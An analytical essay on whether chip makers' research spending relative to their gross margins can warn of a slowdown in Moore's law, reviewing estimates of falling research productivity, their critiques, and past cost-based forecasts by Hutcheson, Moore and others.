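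Industry totals are a poor measure of what it costs to stay at the leading edge, because firms drop out. Suppose four firms each spend $3 billion a year on leading-edge research, for a total of $12 billion. If two drop out and the other two raise their spending to $5 billion each, the total falls to $10 billion even though the cost of staying in the race has risen by two-thirds. Mergers have a similar effect. According to Electronic Design, total spending on chip research grew only 1% in 2015 and 2016, during a wave of more than 90 mergers and acquisitions. That slow growth is weak evidence that the next nodes had become cheaper to develop.

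The test works better if it plots each firm separately and includes every firm that was making leading-edge chips at the start of the period. Leaving out firms that later stopped making them would remove the cases in which research may have become unaffordable.

Equipment makers need a separate plot, because a supplier near its research spending limit could delay the next node for all chip makers while their accounts still looked healthy. Hutcheson charted the two groups separately and argued that a flat equipment market was forcing equipment makers to cap their research, which shifted the work back to chip makers. If he was right, a chip maker's *r* can rise because its suppliers are doing less, even when the total work needed has not changed. An analyst can add the two research budgets and divide by chip revenue, as Hutcheson did in one chart. Adding the two revenues as well would count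 some money twice, since equipment makers' sales are chip makers' capital spending. But the combined figure has no single ceiling, because each group has its own margins and investors.

Inflation should not affect *r* as long as research and revenue are in the same year's dollars, but it does affect a forecast that combines corrected figures from one source with uncorrected figures from another. Soft Machines, for example, corrects research spending for inflation, which makes sense for measuring effort over decades. With inflation at 2%, the 12% growth in the worked example becomes 9.8% after correction. Using that figure in the formula with uncorrected revenue growth of 6% would give about ten years to the ceiling instead of six and a half.

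### How long a lag to allow

Research comes before the chips it makes possible, so changes in the plot should appear some years before changes in chip density. A contributor to the AnandTech forum thread *Celebrating 50 Years of Moore's Law (IEEE Spectrum)* assumed that Intel took two years to develop a manufacturing process and a processor, and added up research spending for the two years before each release ($11.6 billion for its Penryn chips and $20.2 billion for the later Haswell ones). This is a sensible way to match spending to a chip generation, though the two-year figure is a guess.

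The right lag between spending and margins probably differs by type of work. Two to four years seems plausible for a firm tuning a process on existing machines. The lag is far longer for developing new machines, as extreme ultraviolet lithography took more than three decades. A cut in early research might therefore do no visible damage for ten years, and a test with a three-year lag would not show the link between them.

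An analyst has to choose the lag before looking at the results. Spending and density both rise unevenly, and an analyst who tries every lag from one year to ten will probably find one that lines them up. A modest range, such as two to four years for foundries, makes an accidental match less likely.

### Separating process research from chip design

The test works best with a foundry's accounts, because little of a foundry's research spending goes to chip design. A fabless firm's accounts are close to useless, since its *r* may rise merely because it is designing more kinds of chip.

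The plot is harder to interpret for firms that both design and manufacture chips. Few are left outside memory, Intel being the main example, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes that firms specialise in design on the theory that it earns higher margins than manufacturing. If it does, a change in the mix of the two businesses can move both lines on the plot. Suppose a firm's manufacturing business spends 8% of its revenue on research and its design business spends 20%. When the two have equal revenue, *r* is 14% for the whole firm. If design grows to two-thirds of revenue, *r* rises to 16% and gross margin probably rises too, although neither business has changed its research share. These increases would not show whether transistor density was improving faster or slower.

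An analyst could estimate how much such a firm spends on process research by comparing its research spending with that of a foundry working on a similar node. The estimate would be crude, since the foundry may be more efficient or get more help from its suppliers. If a firm reports its manufacturing business separately, those figures are better.

### Whether to add capital spending

A firm might be able to afford the research for a new node but not the factory. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), an American think tank, describes each node as a race that requires tens of billions of dollars up front and early bets on demand that may not exist yet. A test based only on research spending could miss a slowdown that begins when a firm decides not to risk building the factory.

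To include capital spending, the whole calculation should be done in cash. Adding capital spending to research while using the reported gross margin would count the cost of factories twice, because depreciation has already lowered that margin. Suppose depreciation equals 15% of the example firm's revenue. Its gross margin before depreciation is 65%, and after overheads and research it has 41% of revenue left. If it spends 30% of revenue on new factories, 11% remains. Its accounts report an operating margin of 26%, because most of the cost of the new factories will appear only in later years.

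The cash version gives an earlier but less reliable warning. Factory spending comes in large, irregular amounts, and a firm can borrow against a factory more easily than against research. Moore told Scientific American in 1997 that Intel had plants costing more than $2.5 billion and that a shortage of capital did not seem to be a limit. The interviewer then asked whether margins were decreasing, which matters because investors will finance an expensive factory as long as they expect its output to sell at a good margin.

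Depreciation can also make the simpler version misleading. A firm chooses how many years to spread the cost of a machine over. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, explains that Intel lengthened this period because it accepted that Moore's law was slowing and that it would use its equipment for longer. Depreciation on a $25 million machine is $5 million a year over five years and about $3.1 million a year over eight. For a firm with revenue of $100 million, the change raises gross margin by up to two percentage points. A slowdown can therefore raise the ceiling that gross margin sets, so the plot shows more room for research spending when the schedule has already slipped. An analyst should recalculate gross margin with a constant depreciation period, or at least check the cash version, before treating a rising margin as good news.

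It seems best to plot research spending against gross margin first, and capital spending in a second plot. If gross margin comfortably covers research but capital spending strains cash, that would suggest that the cost of factories, rather than the difficulty of shrinking transistors, threatens the schedule.

### What would count for and against the test

A fair test needs a rule that someone could have applied at the time. One workable rule is to issue a warning when a firm's three-year average of *r* has been rising and is within three points of its ceiling. The warning counts as correct if, within the next four years, the firm's next node arrives at least a year late. Lateness should be measured by when the firm reaches the transistor density in its published plan, because a firm can give a new node name to a chip that is barely denser than the last. The required operating margin should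 also be fixed beforehand, for instance at the firm's lowest three-year average in the previous decade.

The following results would support the test:

- Firms that received a warning slipped clearly more often than firms that did not.
- The rise in *r* came before the slip. A late firm loses customers, so its revenue falls and its *r* rises afterwards even if research costs had nothing to do with the delay.
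- Research intensity improved the prediction over operating margin alone. Otherwise the test has only shown that firms in financial trouble perform badly.
- Firms that ran out of room and then received new money, such as a large grant, got back on schedule after a suitable lag.

It would count against the hypothesis if firms slipped while their research spending was well below its supposed ceiling, if firms stayed at that ceiling for years and delivered every node on time, or if density gains slowed across the industry while *r* stayed flat. The International Center for Law & Economics attributes success and failure at each node mainly to execution, meaning how well a firm judges demand, commits capital and delivers on time. If that is correct, many slips should come from badly chosen techniques or poor management, and research budgets would give little warning of them.

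The test would have few cases to draw on. Three firms that each introduce a node every two and a half years produce about 24 cases in twenty years, and these are not independent because the firms buy many of the same machines. If a third of nodes arrive late anyway, two warnings would both come true by luck one time in nine, and three would one time in 27. A couple of famous failures that fit the pattern would therefore be weak support, particularly if an analyst picked them because they were famous.

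## What fifty years of research and progress data show

To run the spending-margin test, an analyst needs to know how fast the research behind each doubling has grown. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives the most careful estimate, an 18-fold rise in researchers per doubling since the early 1970s. The direction of this finding has held up well against criticism, but the size of the increase depends on whose research is included. The study also cannot show whether the extra research caused the progress.

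### How Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity

The calculation rests on one equation:

growth rate of the technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Many models of economic growth treat research productivity as constant, which implies that a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology improving at a fixed percentage rate forever. Bloom and colleagues tested that assumption, with chips as their main example.

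In their September 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate from 1971 to 2014, with a doubling every two years, or a continuous rate of 35% a year. They call this the growth of chip density, but their chart shows transistors per processor. Processors also grew in area over the period, so density rose somewhat more slowly than the transistor count.

For the number of researchers, they added up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world. They then divided each year's total by a skilled wage, the average income of American men with a college degree:

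effective researchers = research spending ÷ skilled wage

Dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers gives the number of skilled people the budget could have hired. This differs from the number actually employed, because research budgets also pay for machines and materials. Without this step, a general rise in wages would look like a fall in research productivity, since the same laboratory would cost more to run. Dividing by American output per person instead gave similar results.

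The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Because the transistor count is assumed to have grown a steady 35% a year, research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If progress is proportional to research, as the equation implies, a research force the size of 1971's would have needed about 36 years to double the transistor count in 2014. The version published in 2020 kept the 18-fold figure.

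### Why the estimates run from 8-fold to 350-fold

The working paper repeats the calculation for several definitions of chip research:

| Research counted | Rise in effective researchers, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| Broad, with the same firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% |
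| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% |

Chip firms also research things that have little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. Under the narrow definition, Bloom and colleagues multiplied each firm's research spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. Intel's share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% by 2010, so this definition excludes most of its recent research. The broad definition includes all research by specialist chip firms and uses patents only to estimate the chip research of conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung. Patents are a crude guide to budgets in either case, because a firm may keep a manufacturing technique secret instead of patenting it.

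Giving conglomerates half weight makes the rise steeper, probably because they did much of the early research, so the change shrinks the 1971 total more than the 2014 total.

The Intel figure has a similar cause. In 1971 Intel was three years old and accounted for 0.4% of the research in the sample. Its budget grew so much mainly because it went from a start-up to the industry's largest research spender. Intel's 347-fold rise is therefore a poor measure of how much harder doubling became, since other firms did nearly all the research at the start.

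The estimated growth in chip research depends heavily on which firms are counted. In the January 2017 draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the baseline increase was 78-fold, alternative estimates ranged from 25-fold to 89-fold, and Intel's research alone grew 1,265-fold. That draft left out IBM, AT&T and the big Japanese electronics groups because their accounts did not separate chip research from everything else. Bloom and colleagues later used patents to estimate how much chip research these conglomerates did. Including them raised the 1971 total so much that Intel's share of it fell from 2.7% to 0.4%, and the baseline increase fell from 78-fold to 18-fold.

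The sample may still leave out some early research, because it covers only company spending and governments also paid for chip research. *Sparking Innovation* (2020), a study by the consultancy Nathan Associates for the Semiconductor Industry Association, describes a large American military programme that supported chip design and manufacturing in the 1970s and 1980s. If governments paid for a larger share of the research then than now, the true rise is smaller than 18-fold.

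The blog Nintil reworked the same data to isolate manufacturing research, which matters most for density, by counting only TSMC and the equipment makers. Their combined spending rose about 15-fold from 1995 to 2015, and their effective researchers about 8-fold. Effective researchers therefore grew about 10.5% a year, more than twice the narrow estimate's 4.8%. Nintil regards the two estimates as agreeing, but its own covers 20 years and the narrow estimate covers 43. Part of the difference in growth rates must come from TSMC's growth, since it was a much smaller firm in 1995. The same distortion affects the Intel figure more strongly.

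### Turning the estimate back into dollars

A test of whether firms can afford the research should use dollars, because a count of effective researchers leaves out wage growth. The skilled wage in the data rose from $48,450 in 1995 to $92,898 in 2015, or 3.3% a year. Combined with the baseline 6.8% annual growth in effective researchers, this means the research bill grows about 10% a year and doubles every seven years.

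Suppose a firm spends 14% of its revenue on research and can afford at most 20%, as in the earlier worked example. If its research spending grows at this rate and its revenue grows 6.8% a year, as worldwide chip sales did from 2001 to 2024, it reaches the 20% limit in about ten years. Under the narrow definition, research spending grows about 8% a year, and the firm reaches the limit in about 23 years.

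Both forecasts use firms' actual spending as a measure of what the schedule required, which is valid only if the just-enough argument is correct. Under the budget-share rule, research grew because sales did, and the 10% shows what firms could afford rather than what the next node needed. An analyst who puts the estimate of Bloom and colleagues into the spending-margin formula therefore assumes the answer to the main question.

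### What the constant growth rate hides

With the growth rate fixed at 35%, research productivity is 35% divided by the number of effective researchers, so measured productivity falls whenever research spending raises that number. Testing whether research causes progress requires comparing periods of fast and slow progress, but assuming constant growth removes any difference between them.

The calculated fall in research productivity could mean either that doubling became harder or that chip firms became careless with their spending. If firms had wasted half the money they added after 1990, the number of effective researchers would have risen just as much, and measured productivity would have fallen by the same amount.

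Bloom and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and point out that any slowing of Moore's law would strengthen their finding. They are right, because less progress from more research means a larger fall in productivity. But this argument supports only their claim that productivity fell, and doesn't show what would have happened if firms had spent less.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" suggests that research productivity in chips may have fallen so fast because firms expanded research so fast, which used up the easier improvements sooner. Segerstrom's model has the same feature. If this is right, the 6.8% annual decline in productivity depends on how fast research grew, and it is a poor guide to a future in which research grows at a very different rate.

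### Objections to the 18-fold figure

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971.

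This complaint about the word "ideas" is fair, and Bloom and colleagues themselves wrote that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But the complaint does little to weaken their chip result, because Moore's law is a claim about percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues agree that the definition of an idea is irrelevant to whether a constant number of researchers can sustain Moore's law.

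Their other objection is that a few plausible adjustments could make the 18-fold rise disappear:

| Adjustment | Rise in researchers needed per doubling |
|---|---|
| Count only semiconductor research, as in the narrow definition | 8-fold |
| Remove work on solar cells, sensors and other devices that also count as semiconductors | 4-fold |
| Allow for talented engineers leaving for software | None |
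| Allow for firms becoming older and more bureaucratic | Halved |

Guzey and colleagues say they do not believe the final figure and find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. They offer the exercise to show that the estimate is fragile. Bloom and colleagues, in a reply printed with the essay, ask whether anyone really believes that as many researchers of equal quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

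The adjustment for talent is the largest and the least certain. It is based on the assumptions that the typical chip researcher went from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75%, and that this reduced each researcher's output of ideas to a quarter of its earlier level. Bloom and colleagues argue that dividing research spending by wages already accounts for such a change, since less able researchers earn less and so add less to the total. Guzey and colleagues respond that pay varies much less than ability, which may well be true.

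The last two adjustments should not be made, however, when the question is whether firms can afford the schedule. A firm that needs four engineers where one was once enough has to pay all four, whatever the reason. It also has to pay for duplicated work. Bloom and colleagues consider the possibility that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas, because some of them repeat each other's work. They account for this by raising the number of effective researchers to the power of 3/4, which reduces the fall in productivity from 18-fold to about 9-fold but does not change what firms pay.

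The 4-fold figure, about 3% a year before adding wage growth, is therefore a reasonable lower bound, though it rests on a guess that half of semiconductor patents now concern other devices. Even at this lower bound, research spending per doubling rose faster than skilled wages for four decades.

### Computing performance instead of transistors

Richard Jones, who writes the blog Soft Machines, accepts that research productivity fell but thinks Bloom and colleagues measured the wrong output. Users want computing power, and do not care how many transistors provide it. He took the performance of successive processors from a standard textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson, and found that growth had slowed twice:

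| Period | Growth in processor performance per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2014 | 9% | 8 years |

The research cost of a doubling is the yearly research budget multiplied by the number of years a doubling takes. Jones found that this cost, adjusted for inflation, rose about 18% a year for the whole industry and for Intel alone. At that rate, it doubles about every four years. He calls the calculation a bit crude because he used the yearly figures without smoothing them.

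Much of the increase comes from the slowdown. When the doubling time goes from 1.7 to 8 years, the cost of a doubling rises almost fivefold even if the annual budget stays the same. Intel spent $12 billion on research in 2015, so if performance grew 9% a year, a doubling would cost about $97 billion, close to Jones's figure of over $100 billion. But this calculation counts all of Intel's research as spending on processor performance, including work on chips that use less power. The 18% is therefore best read as an upper estimate, and it does not apply to density.

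In Jones's chart, research spending grew exponentially until about 2000, levelled off, and rose again from 2010. Performance growth slowed from about 2003, three or four years after spending levelled off. This is the order we would expect if spending trends gave early warning of a slowdown.

### Whether heat explains the sequence better

The end of Dennard scaling is a better explanation of the break in performance, and that explanation does not depend on research budgets. Jones himself dated the break to about 2004 and attributed it to heat in an earlier Soft Machines post, *Economics after Moore's Law*.

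Density also kept growing after performance slowed. If too little research had caused the slowdown, density growth should have slowed at about the same time, since the same budgets paid for both. Heat explains why speed suffered and density did not. Performance growth fell again after 2011, although research spending had already started to rise. This is weaker evidence against a research shortage, because the performance data stop in 2014, when the extra research would barely have had time to take effect.

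Jones's sequence is a single episode with a well-understood physical cause, so it is weak evidence that the flattening of research slowed performance gains. More research on processor design, or on software that splits a task among several processors, might still have reduced the slowdown by making better use of the extra transistors.

The decade of flat research is more informative about transistor density. Research stopped growing around the time that chip sales collapsed in 2001, and that slump had little to do with how hard the next node was to develop. The slump is therefore close to the kind of outside shock that could distinguish between the rival explanations. If research productivity had kept falling by 6.8% a year, ten years of flat research would have cut transistor growth from 35% to about 18% a year, but by most accounts it stayed much closer to 35%.

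One possible explanation is that firms were spending more than they needed in the 1990s and so had room to economise. Another is that research productivity stopped falling for a time, in which case the 6.8% average includes long stretches when doubling got no harder.

Research from the 1990s may also have sustained the nodes of the 2000s, so that any later weakness in research spending took years to show. Jones notes that the fall in cost per transistor began to level off after 2011, and that Intel later announced a move from a two-year cycle to a three-year one. A lag of about ten years between research and density would fit that timing, but a lag chosen after seeing the dates is weak evidence. Physical limits, which were tightening over the same years, would also fit.

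### Density against the calendar and against spending

If research drives density, spending should predict transistor counts better than the date does. In an informal online exchange in late 2025, a contributor tested this by plotting transistor counts up to 2010 against the year, the industry's yearly revenue and investment, and its cumulative investment. The year fit best, cumulative investment fit almost as well, and yearly revenue and investment fit clearly worse. Delaying the investment figures by three years made no important difference. An AI model generated the plots and nobody checked them formally, so they are a hint at most.

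The small gap between the calendar and cumulative investment is about what one would expect. If investment grows at a steady rate *g*, the total invested up to any year is that year's investment divided by *g*, so the total also grows at rate *g*. On a logarithmic scale, the year, yearly investment and cumulative investment all give straight lines, so comparing their fit cannot separate them. They differ only because real investment jumps in booms and drops in slumps.

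The plots therefore suggest that booms and slumps in chip spending had little visible effect on transistor counts. This fits the just-enough argument, since firms would protect the schedule in bad years and keep the surplus in good ones. It fits equally well with the idea that more money cannot speed up some development steps. It also fits the view that research matters but works slowly, because a stock of knowledge built up over decades barely changes in one bad year. Cumulative investment smooths out the slumps in the same way, which may fully explain its better fit. A learning curve would give a similar line, since cumulative output also grew steadily.

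Another participant asked why moderate changes in spending should have no visible effect on the trend if a very large change would break it. The first contributor agreed that a complete halt to investment would break it. One suggested answer was that much of the progress has to happen in sequence, and that forces speeding it up and slowing it down roughly cancel unless they are very large, but nobody in the exchange tested this. The first contributor also expected that after 2010 cumulative investment would predict progress better than the date does, but only because firms cut investment growth in response to the slowing of Moore's law. In that case, a chart in which investment and density slow together would reflect the effect of progress on spending.

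### What research budgets follow

The Nathan Associates study turns from what research achieves to what determines research budgets. The consultancy fitted an equation for private chip research, using logarithms so that each coefficient is an elasticity, the percentage change in research that goes with a 1% change in something else. Leaving out three further variables, the result was

ln(private research) = 0.746 × ln(last year's sales) + 0.424 × ln(federal research five years earlier) + other terms

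A firm that spent a fixed share of last year's revenue on research would have a sales elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.746, a 10% rise in sales goes with a rise of about 7.4% in research spending the next year, which resembles a fixed-share rule with some smoothing. Because research spending changes proportionally less than sales, research intensity jumps in slumps and falls in booms.

The federal coefficient is harder to reconcile with the just-enough argument, which implies that firms use public money in place of their own. Nathan Associates concluded instead that federal research attracts private research. But early university research, unlike a subsidy to a firm, may open up projects that no firm could have started. In one of the study's examples, a 1996 military research contract paid for work on FinFETs, transistors that stand up from the surface of the chip, and firms brought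 them to market in 2011. Public research of this kind would raise private budgets even if each firm spent no more than it had to.

The estimates themselves deserve little weight:

- The equation has six coefficients and only 17 yearly observations.
- The federal figures before 2003 are extrapolations. The dates of the other data imply that the sample runs from 2001 to 2017, so with a five-year lag, seven of the 17 federal figures are not real observations.
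- Research, sales and federal spending mostly rose over the period, and a regression on their levels can easily find a connection between things that merely grew together.
- The text gives the federal coefficient as significant at the 10% level, while the table marks it as significant at the 1% level.
- The federal total is very broad. Its "semiconductor" part for 2019 includes $339 million for facilities that house leading supercomputers.

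The equation also does not measure how hard the next node was. It cannot show whether firms would have increased research in response to a harder node, because difficulty, sales and research may all have increased together.

Nathan Associates nevertheless used the equation to estimate how fast research spending must grow to sustain Moore's law. They took the finding that research productivity halves every ten years and concluded that private research spending must double every ten years. Federal research spending would then have to rise by 236% in a decade to produce that doubling, since 100 ÷ 0.424 is about 236.

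Both steps contain errors. The number of effective researchers must double in ten years, so with skilled wages rising 3.3% a year, spending in dollars would have to double in about seven. The second step wrongly applies an elasticity unchanged to very large increases. In an equation with logarithms, doubling private research takes a federal increase of roughly 410%, a factor of 2^(1 ÷ 0.424), or about 5.1.

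That calculation also leaves out sales. By the study's equation, sales growth of 7% a year would raise private research by about two-thirds in ten years without any new federal money. The study's purpose was to persuade the government to fund more research, and its 236% figure should not count as an estimate of what Moore's law requires.

### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

Recent work on the wider economy questions whether falling research productivity means that ideas are running out. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years. They split the path from research to growth into two links, using patents to stand for ideas:

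research → patents → growth in output per worker

Patents per unit of research went up over the period. A given percentage increase in research raised patents by at least as large a percentage as before, and firms whose patents grew faster still saw their output per worker grow faster. The growth that patents did not account for declined. Fort and colleagues conclude that firms' own efforts to innovate matter as much to growth as they did four decades ago.

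A related explanation for the productivity slowdown, from an essay in the magazine Asterisk, is that ideas may have become harder to sell. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, argues that adding researchers, human or artificial, is the way to restore growth if Bloom and colleagues are right about the economy as a whole, but that it will help less if something other than a shortage of ideas is holding growth back.

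This does not overturn the result for chips, because Fort and colleagues measured output per worker at firms in every industry, while Moore's law concerns transistors. Patents are also a doubtful measure of progress in density, since a firm can file more for smaller steps or for products unrelated to shrinking transistors. Intel's falling share of semiconductor patents shows how far a chip firm's inventions can move away from the work of keeping up with Moore's law.

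Their distinction still matters for interpreting the 18-fold figure. Chip engineers may produce as many inventions per dollar as they ever did, with each invention adding a smaller percentage to density. Or inventions may be as useful as before but take more people to find. Either way, each doubling requires more research spending, so a firm deciding whether it can afford the next node faces the same problem. The remedy differs, because more efficient laboratories would help more if inventions are harder to find than if the remaining improvements are small.

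## Forecasts that read a slowdown from spending, and how they turned out

Since the 1990s, several people in the chip industry have forecast from rising costs that Moore's law would slow, and their forecasts are now old enough to check. They extended the trends in cost and revenue until the result looked unaffordable. This is a cruder version of the spending-margin test, since none of them plotted research spending against margins.

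### Hutcheson's forecast for 2020

Hutcheson made the most explicit of these forecasts in *The R&D Crisis* (2005). He assumed that, from 2004, chip revenue would grow 6.5% a year and combined research spending by chip makers and equipment makers would grow 12.2%. At those rates, research spending would reach 40% of chip revenue by 2020, which he called clearly unaffordable.

These growth rates imply a share of about 17% in 2004. Over 16 years, research outgrows revenue by a factor of

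(1.122 ÷ 1.065)^16 ≈ 2.3

and 40% ÷ 2.3 is about 17%.

Hutcheson argued that research spending could not keep growing at 12% long enough to reach 40% of revenue, but he did not say when that growth would have to stop. The date depends heavily on the largest share that firms could afford. At his rates, research would pass 20% of revenue in about 2007 and 30% in about 2014.

Hutcheson thought that once research spending grew more slowly, either Moore's law would slow too or the industry would have to get more out of each research dollar. He argued for efficiency because he feared that a slower Moore's law would start a downward spiral in sales and research. In his data, research spending per node grew by an average of 33% a year before the industry formed consortia such as SEMATECH, and by 12% a year afterwards. This is weak evidence that consortia saved money, because spending in a very young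 industry grows quickly from a small base.

He also thought the return on research had become too low for equipment makers, which were already capping their research spending in a flat market. If he was right, that part of the industry had reached its limit on research spending by 2005.

### What happened to the research share

In 2020, chip firms spent $68.4 billion on research, or 14.2% of their revenue, according to Design & Reuse's *Industry R&D Spending To Rise 4% After Hitting Record in 2020* (2021). That figure excludes equipment makers, whose research Hutcheson had counted. Equipment makers spent about $8 billion in 2019, judging by the estimates of Varas and colleagues, and including them raises the 2020 share to about 16%. Hutcheson had projected that the share would more than double, but it had fallen slightly.

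The 14.2% comes from the McClean Report, an annual industry survey that the research firm IC Insights used to publish and TechInsights now publishes. Semiconductor Digest gives the survey's average for 1978 to 2019 as 14.6%, along with the figures for 2017 to 2019. The table's other years come from IC Insights (2022) and DIGITIMES's *TechInsights*, and the revisions come from EDACafe (2022).

| Year | Research as a share of worldwide chip sales | Research spending |
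|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 15.5% | $50.8 billion |
| 2012 | 16.9% | $53.8 billion |
| 2017 | 13.5% | |
| 2018 | 13.0% | |
| 2019 | 14.6%, later revised to 15.1% | |
| 2020 | 14.2%, later revised to 14.5% | $68.4 billion |
| 2021 | 13.1% | $80.5 billion |
| 2023 | 17.7% | $98.8 billion |

Memory chips, whose prices swing widely, caused most of the movement in research's share of sales between 2017 and 2019. Memory revenue grew so fast in 2017 and 2018 that the share shrank. In 2019, research spending fell by 1%, but its share of sales rose because memory revenue fell by 33% and the whole chip market by 12%. The falls in research spending and total chip sales are enough to explain the rebound, since 13.0% × 0.99 ÷ 0.88 is 14.6%.

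The 17.7% for 2023 is also partly the result of a slump, because sales were lower that year than in 2021. But research spending had grown by about 11% a year in between. TechSpot reports that the 20 largest chip firms spent nearly $99 billion on research in 2024, 17% more than the year before. If their share of the total was the same as in 2023, the whole industry spent about $115 billion, or roughly 18% of sales. A slump cannot explain the 2024 percentage, because sales rose by a fifth that year.

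US firms spent $76.8 billion on chip research in 2025. In 2023, they did about 62% of the world's chip research. If that proportion still held in 2025, the world total was about $124 billion, or about 16% of worldwide chip sales of $795.6 billion.

The share has probably fallen much further in 2026. Worldwide chip revenue reached $425 billion in the second quarter alone, more than half the total for all of 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in *Global semiconductor revenue hits record US$425B in 2Q26* (Chen, 2026). AI demand and high memory prices drove the increase. If sales for the year reach the projected $1.5 trillion, firms would have to spend $240 billion on research, nearly twice the 2025 estimate, to keep the share at 16%.

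The worldwide average also combines very different businesses. In 2023, firms based in the Americas spent 21.5% of sales on research, compared with 10.2% at South Korean firms and 7.0% at Taiwanese ones, according to DIGITIMES. Edaily reported that among the ten largest chip companies in 2025, the share ranged from 26.1% at Intel to 6.7% at the memory maker SK Hynix. Taiwanese and South Korean firms make most of the world's densest chips, yet spend a low share of sales on research. American firms design more and manufacture less, and their share of worldwide research spending rose from 56% in 2012 to 62% in 2023, so a rising average may partly reflect more chip design.

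### Why research did not grow at 12% a year

Hutcheson assumed that revenue would grow 6.5% a year, close to the 6.8% annual growth in worldwide chip sales from 2001 to 2024. He was wrong about research spending, which grew only slightly faster than sales at American firms over the same period, at 7.5% a year against 6.7%, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Starting in 2001, a slump year, makes sales growth look faster. From the 2000 peak, worldwide sales grew only 4.8% a year.

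In 2005, simply assuming that research would keep its usual share of chip revenue would have given a better forecast, within about a point of the 2020 figure. Rhines describes that share as "a relatively constant 14%" for more than thirty years, and TechInsights (2025) puts the average since 1990 at 15.2%. Rhines (2016) asked whether a wave of mergers would end the pattern, since companies announcing a merger usually promise to cut expenses. The share dipped in the next two years, but the cause was a surge in sales.

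The 12.2% growth rate for research spending may have been a poor guide even in 2005. It is close to the average Hutcheson found for the period since the consortia began in the 1980s, whereas he measured his 6% revenue growth from 1995, an unusually good year for sales because a shortage of memory chips had driven up prices. If he took the two rates from different periods, he was comparing research growth that included the boom years with revenue growth that mostly came after them. Soft Machines' chart of inflation-adjusted research spending also levels off in about 2000, so the growth he projected may already have ended.

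The downward spiral did not happen either. The McClean figures imply that chip sales grew about 6.5% a year from 2011 to 2021, the decade in which Intel announced that its nodes would take three years instead of two. Sales then rose 26% in 2025. Customers evidently buy chips for reasons other than transistor density, so slower scaling need not leave research short of money. A sharp fall in demand for AI chips could still start the spiral, but slower scaling would not be the cause.

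Hutcheson's warning about equipment makers held up better, at least for a time. He described research costs shifting back to chip makers, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC did fund the research programme behind ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, according to The Fab's *Running Faster?*, a chapter of an unsigned online history of the industry. But the flat market behind his warning did not last. SEMI reported record sales for 2025, and American equipment makers spend about 11% of their sales on research.

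### Forecasts based on factory costs

Moore had made a similar argument about factories ten years before Hutcheson. When he helped found Intel in 1968, a typical piece of manufacturing equipment cost about $12,000. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years. That is a thousandfold increase in about three decades, or 27% a year. The machines handled no more wafers per hour than before, although each wafer had 16 times the area.

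The machine cost of processing a given area of silicon had therefore risen about 60-fold. But the number of components in that area had risen several thousandfold since 1959, so the machine cost per transistor had still fallen greatly. Moore was concerned about the total cost. New factories cost over $2 billion, he expected $3 billion factories by 1998, and costs were rising far faster than the industry's revenue. Firms had made up the difference by producing fewer defective chips and keeping their machines busier, but he saw little room for further improvement in either.

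He did not think revenue could catch up. Chips were about 0.1% of world output in 1986 and, on the existing trend, would reach 1% in 2005 and 10% in 2025, but he said much more than 1% would surprise him. He concluded that "financial realities" would control the rate of technological progress.

For several years nodes instead came faster, every two years rather than every three. Moore was right that revenue growth would moderate. Chip sales in 2024 were still only about 0.6% of world output, though projected sales for 2026 would slightly exceed 1%.

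Factory costs also grew more slowly than he feared. If they had kept doubling every four years, as Rock's law predicts, a factory that cost $3 billion in 2000 would have cost $192 billion by 2024, or 30% of that year's chip sales. The usual figure for an advanced factory is about $20 billion, or 3% of sales. The Fab gives costs of $200 million in 1980, about $3 billion in 2000 and up to $20 billion in 2020, so growth slowed from 14% a year to 10%, although it describes the cost curve as having steepened by 2017. Newer factories also process more wafers, so the cost of a given capacity rose even more slowly.

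The cost of a factory nevertheless rose from about 1.5% of world sales in 2000 to 3% in 2024. The industry paid for this partly by having fewer firms. The Fab counts perhaps a dozen companies with leading-edge logic processes in the 1990s and 2000s, and three by 2020. With three firms sharing a market instead of twelve, each has four times the sales to pay for a factory, which is enough to cover two doublings of factory cost, or eight years of Rock's law. The industry cannot repeat this for long, since going from three firms to one would cover only about six more years.

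In Evertiq's *Is Moore's Law becoming academic?* (2009), Len Jelinek, an analyst at the research firm iSuppli, forecast that below about 20 nanometres chip makers would be unable to recover the cost of their machines through volume production, so Moore's law would continue only in the laboratory. TSMC was mass-producing 7-nanometre chips for iPhones by 2018, and denser nodes followed. Node names exaggerate the progress, but density did increase several times after his limit. The forecast failed because a few customers, including Apple and later Nvidia, sold enough expensive products to pay for the factories. Jelinek was closer to right about cost per transistor, which levelled off from about 2012, according to Qualcomm data cited by Stanford University.

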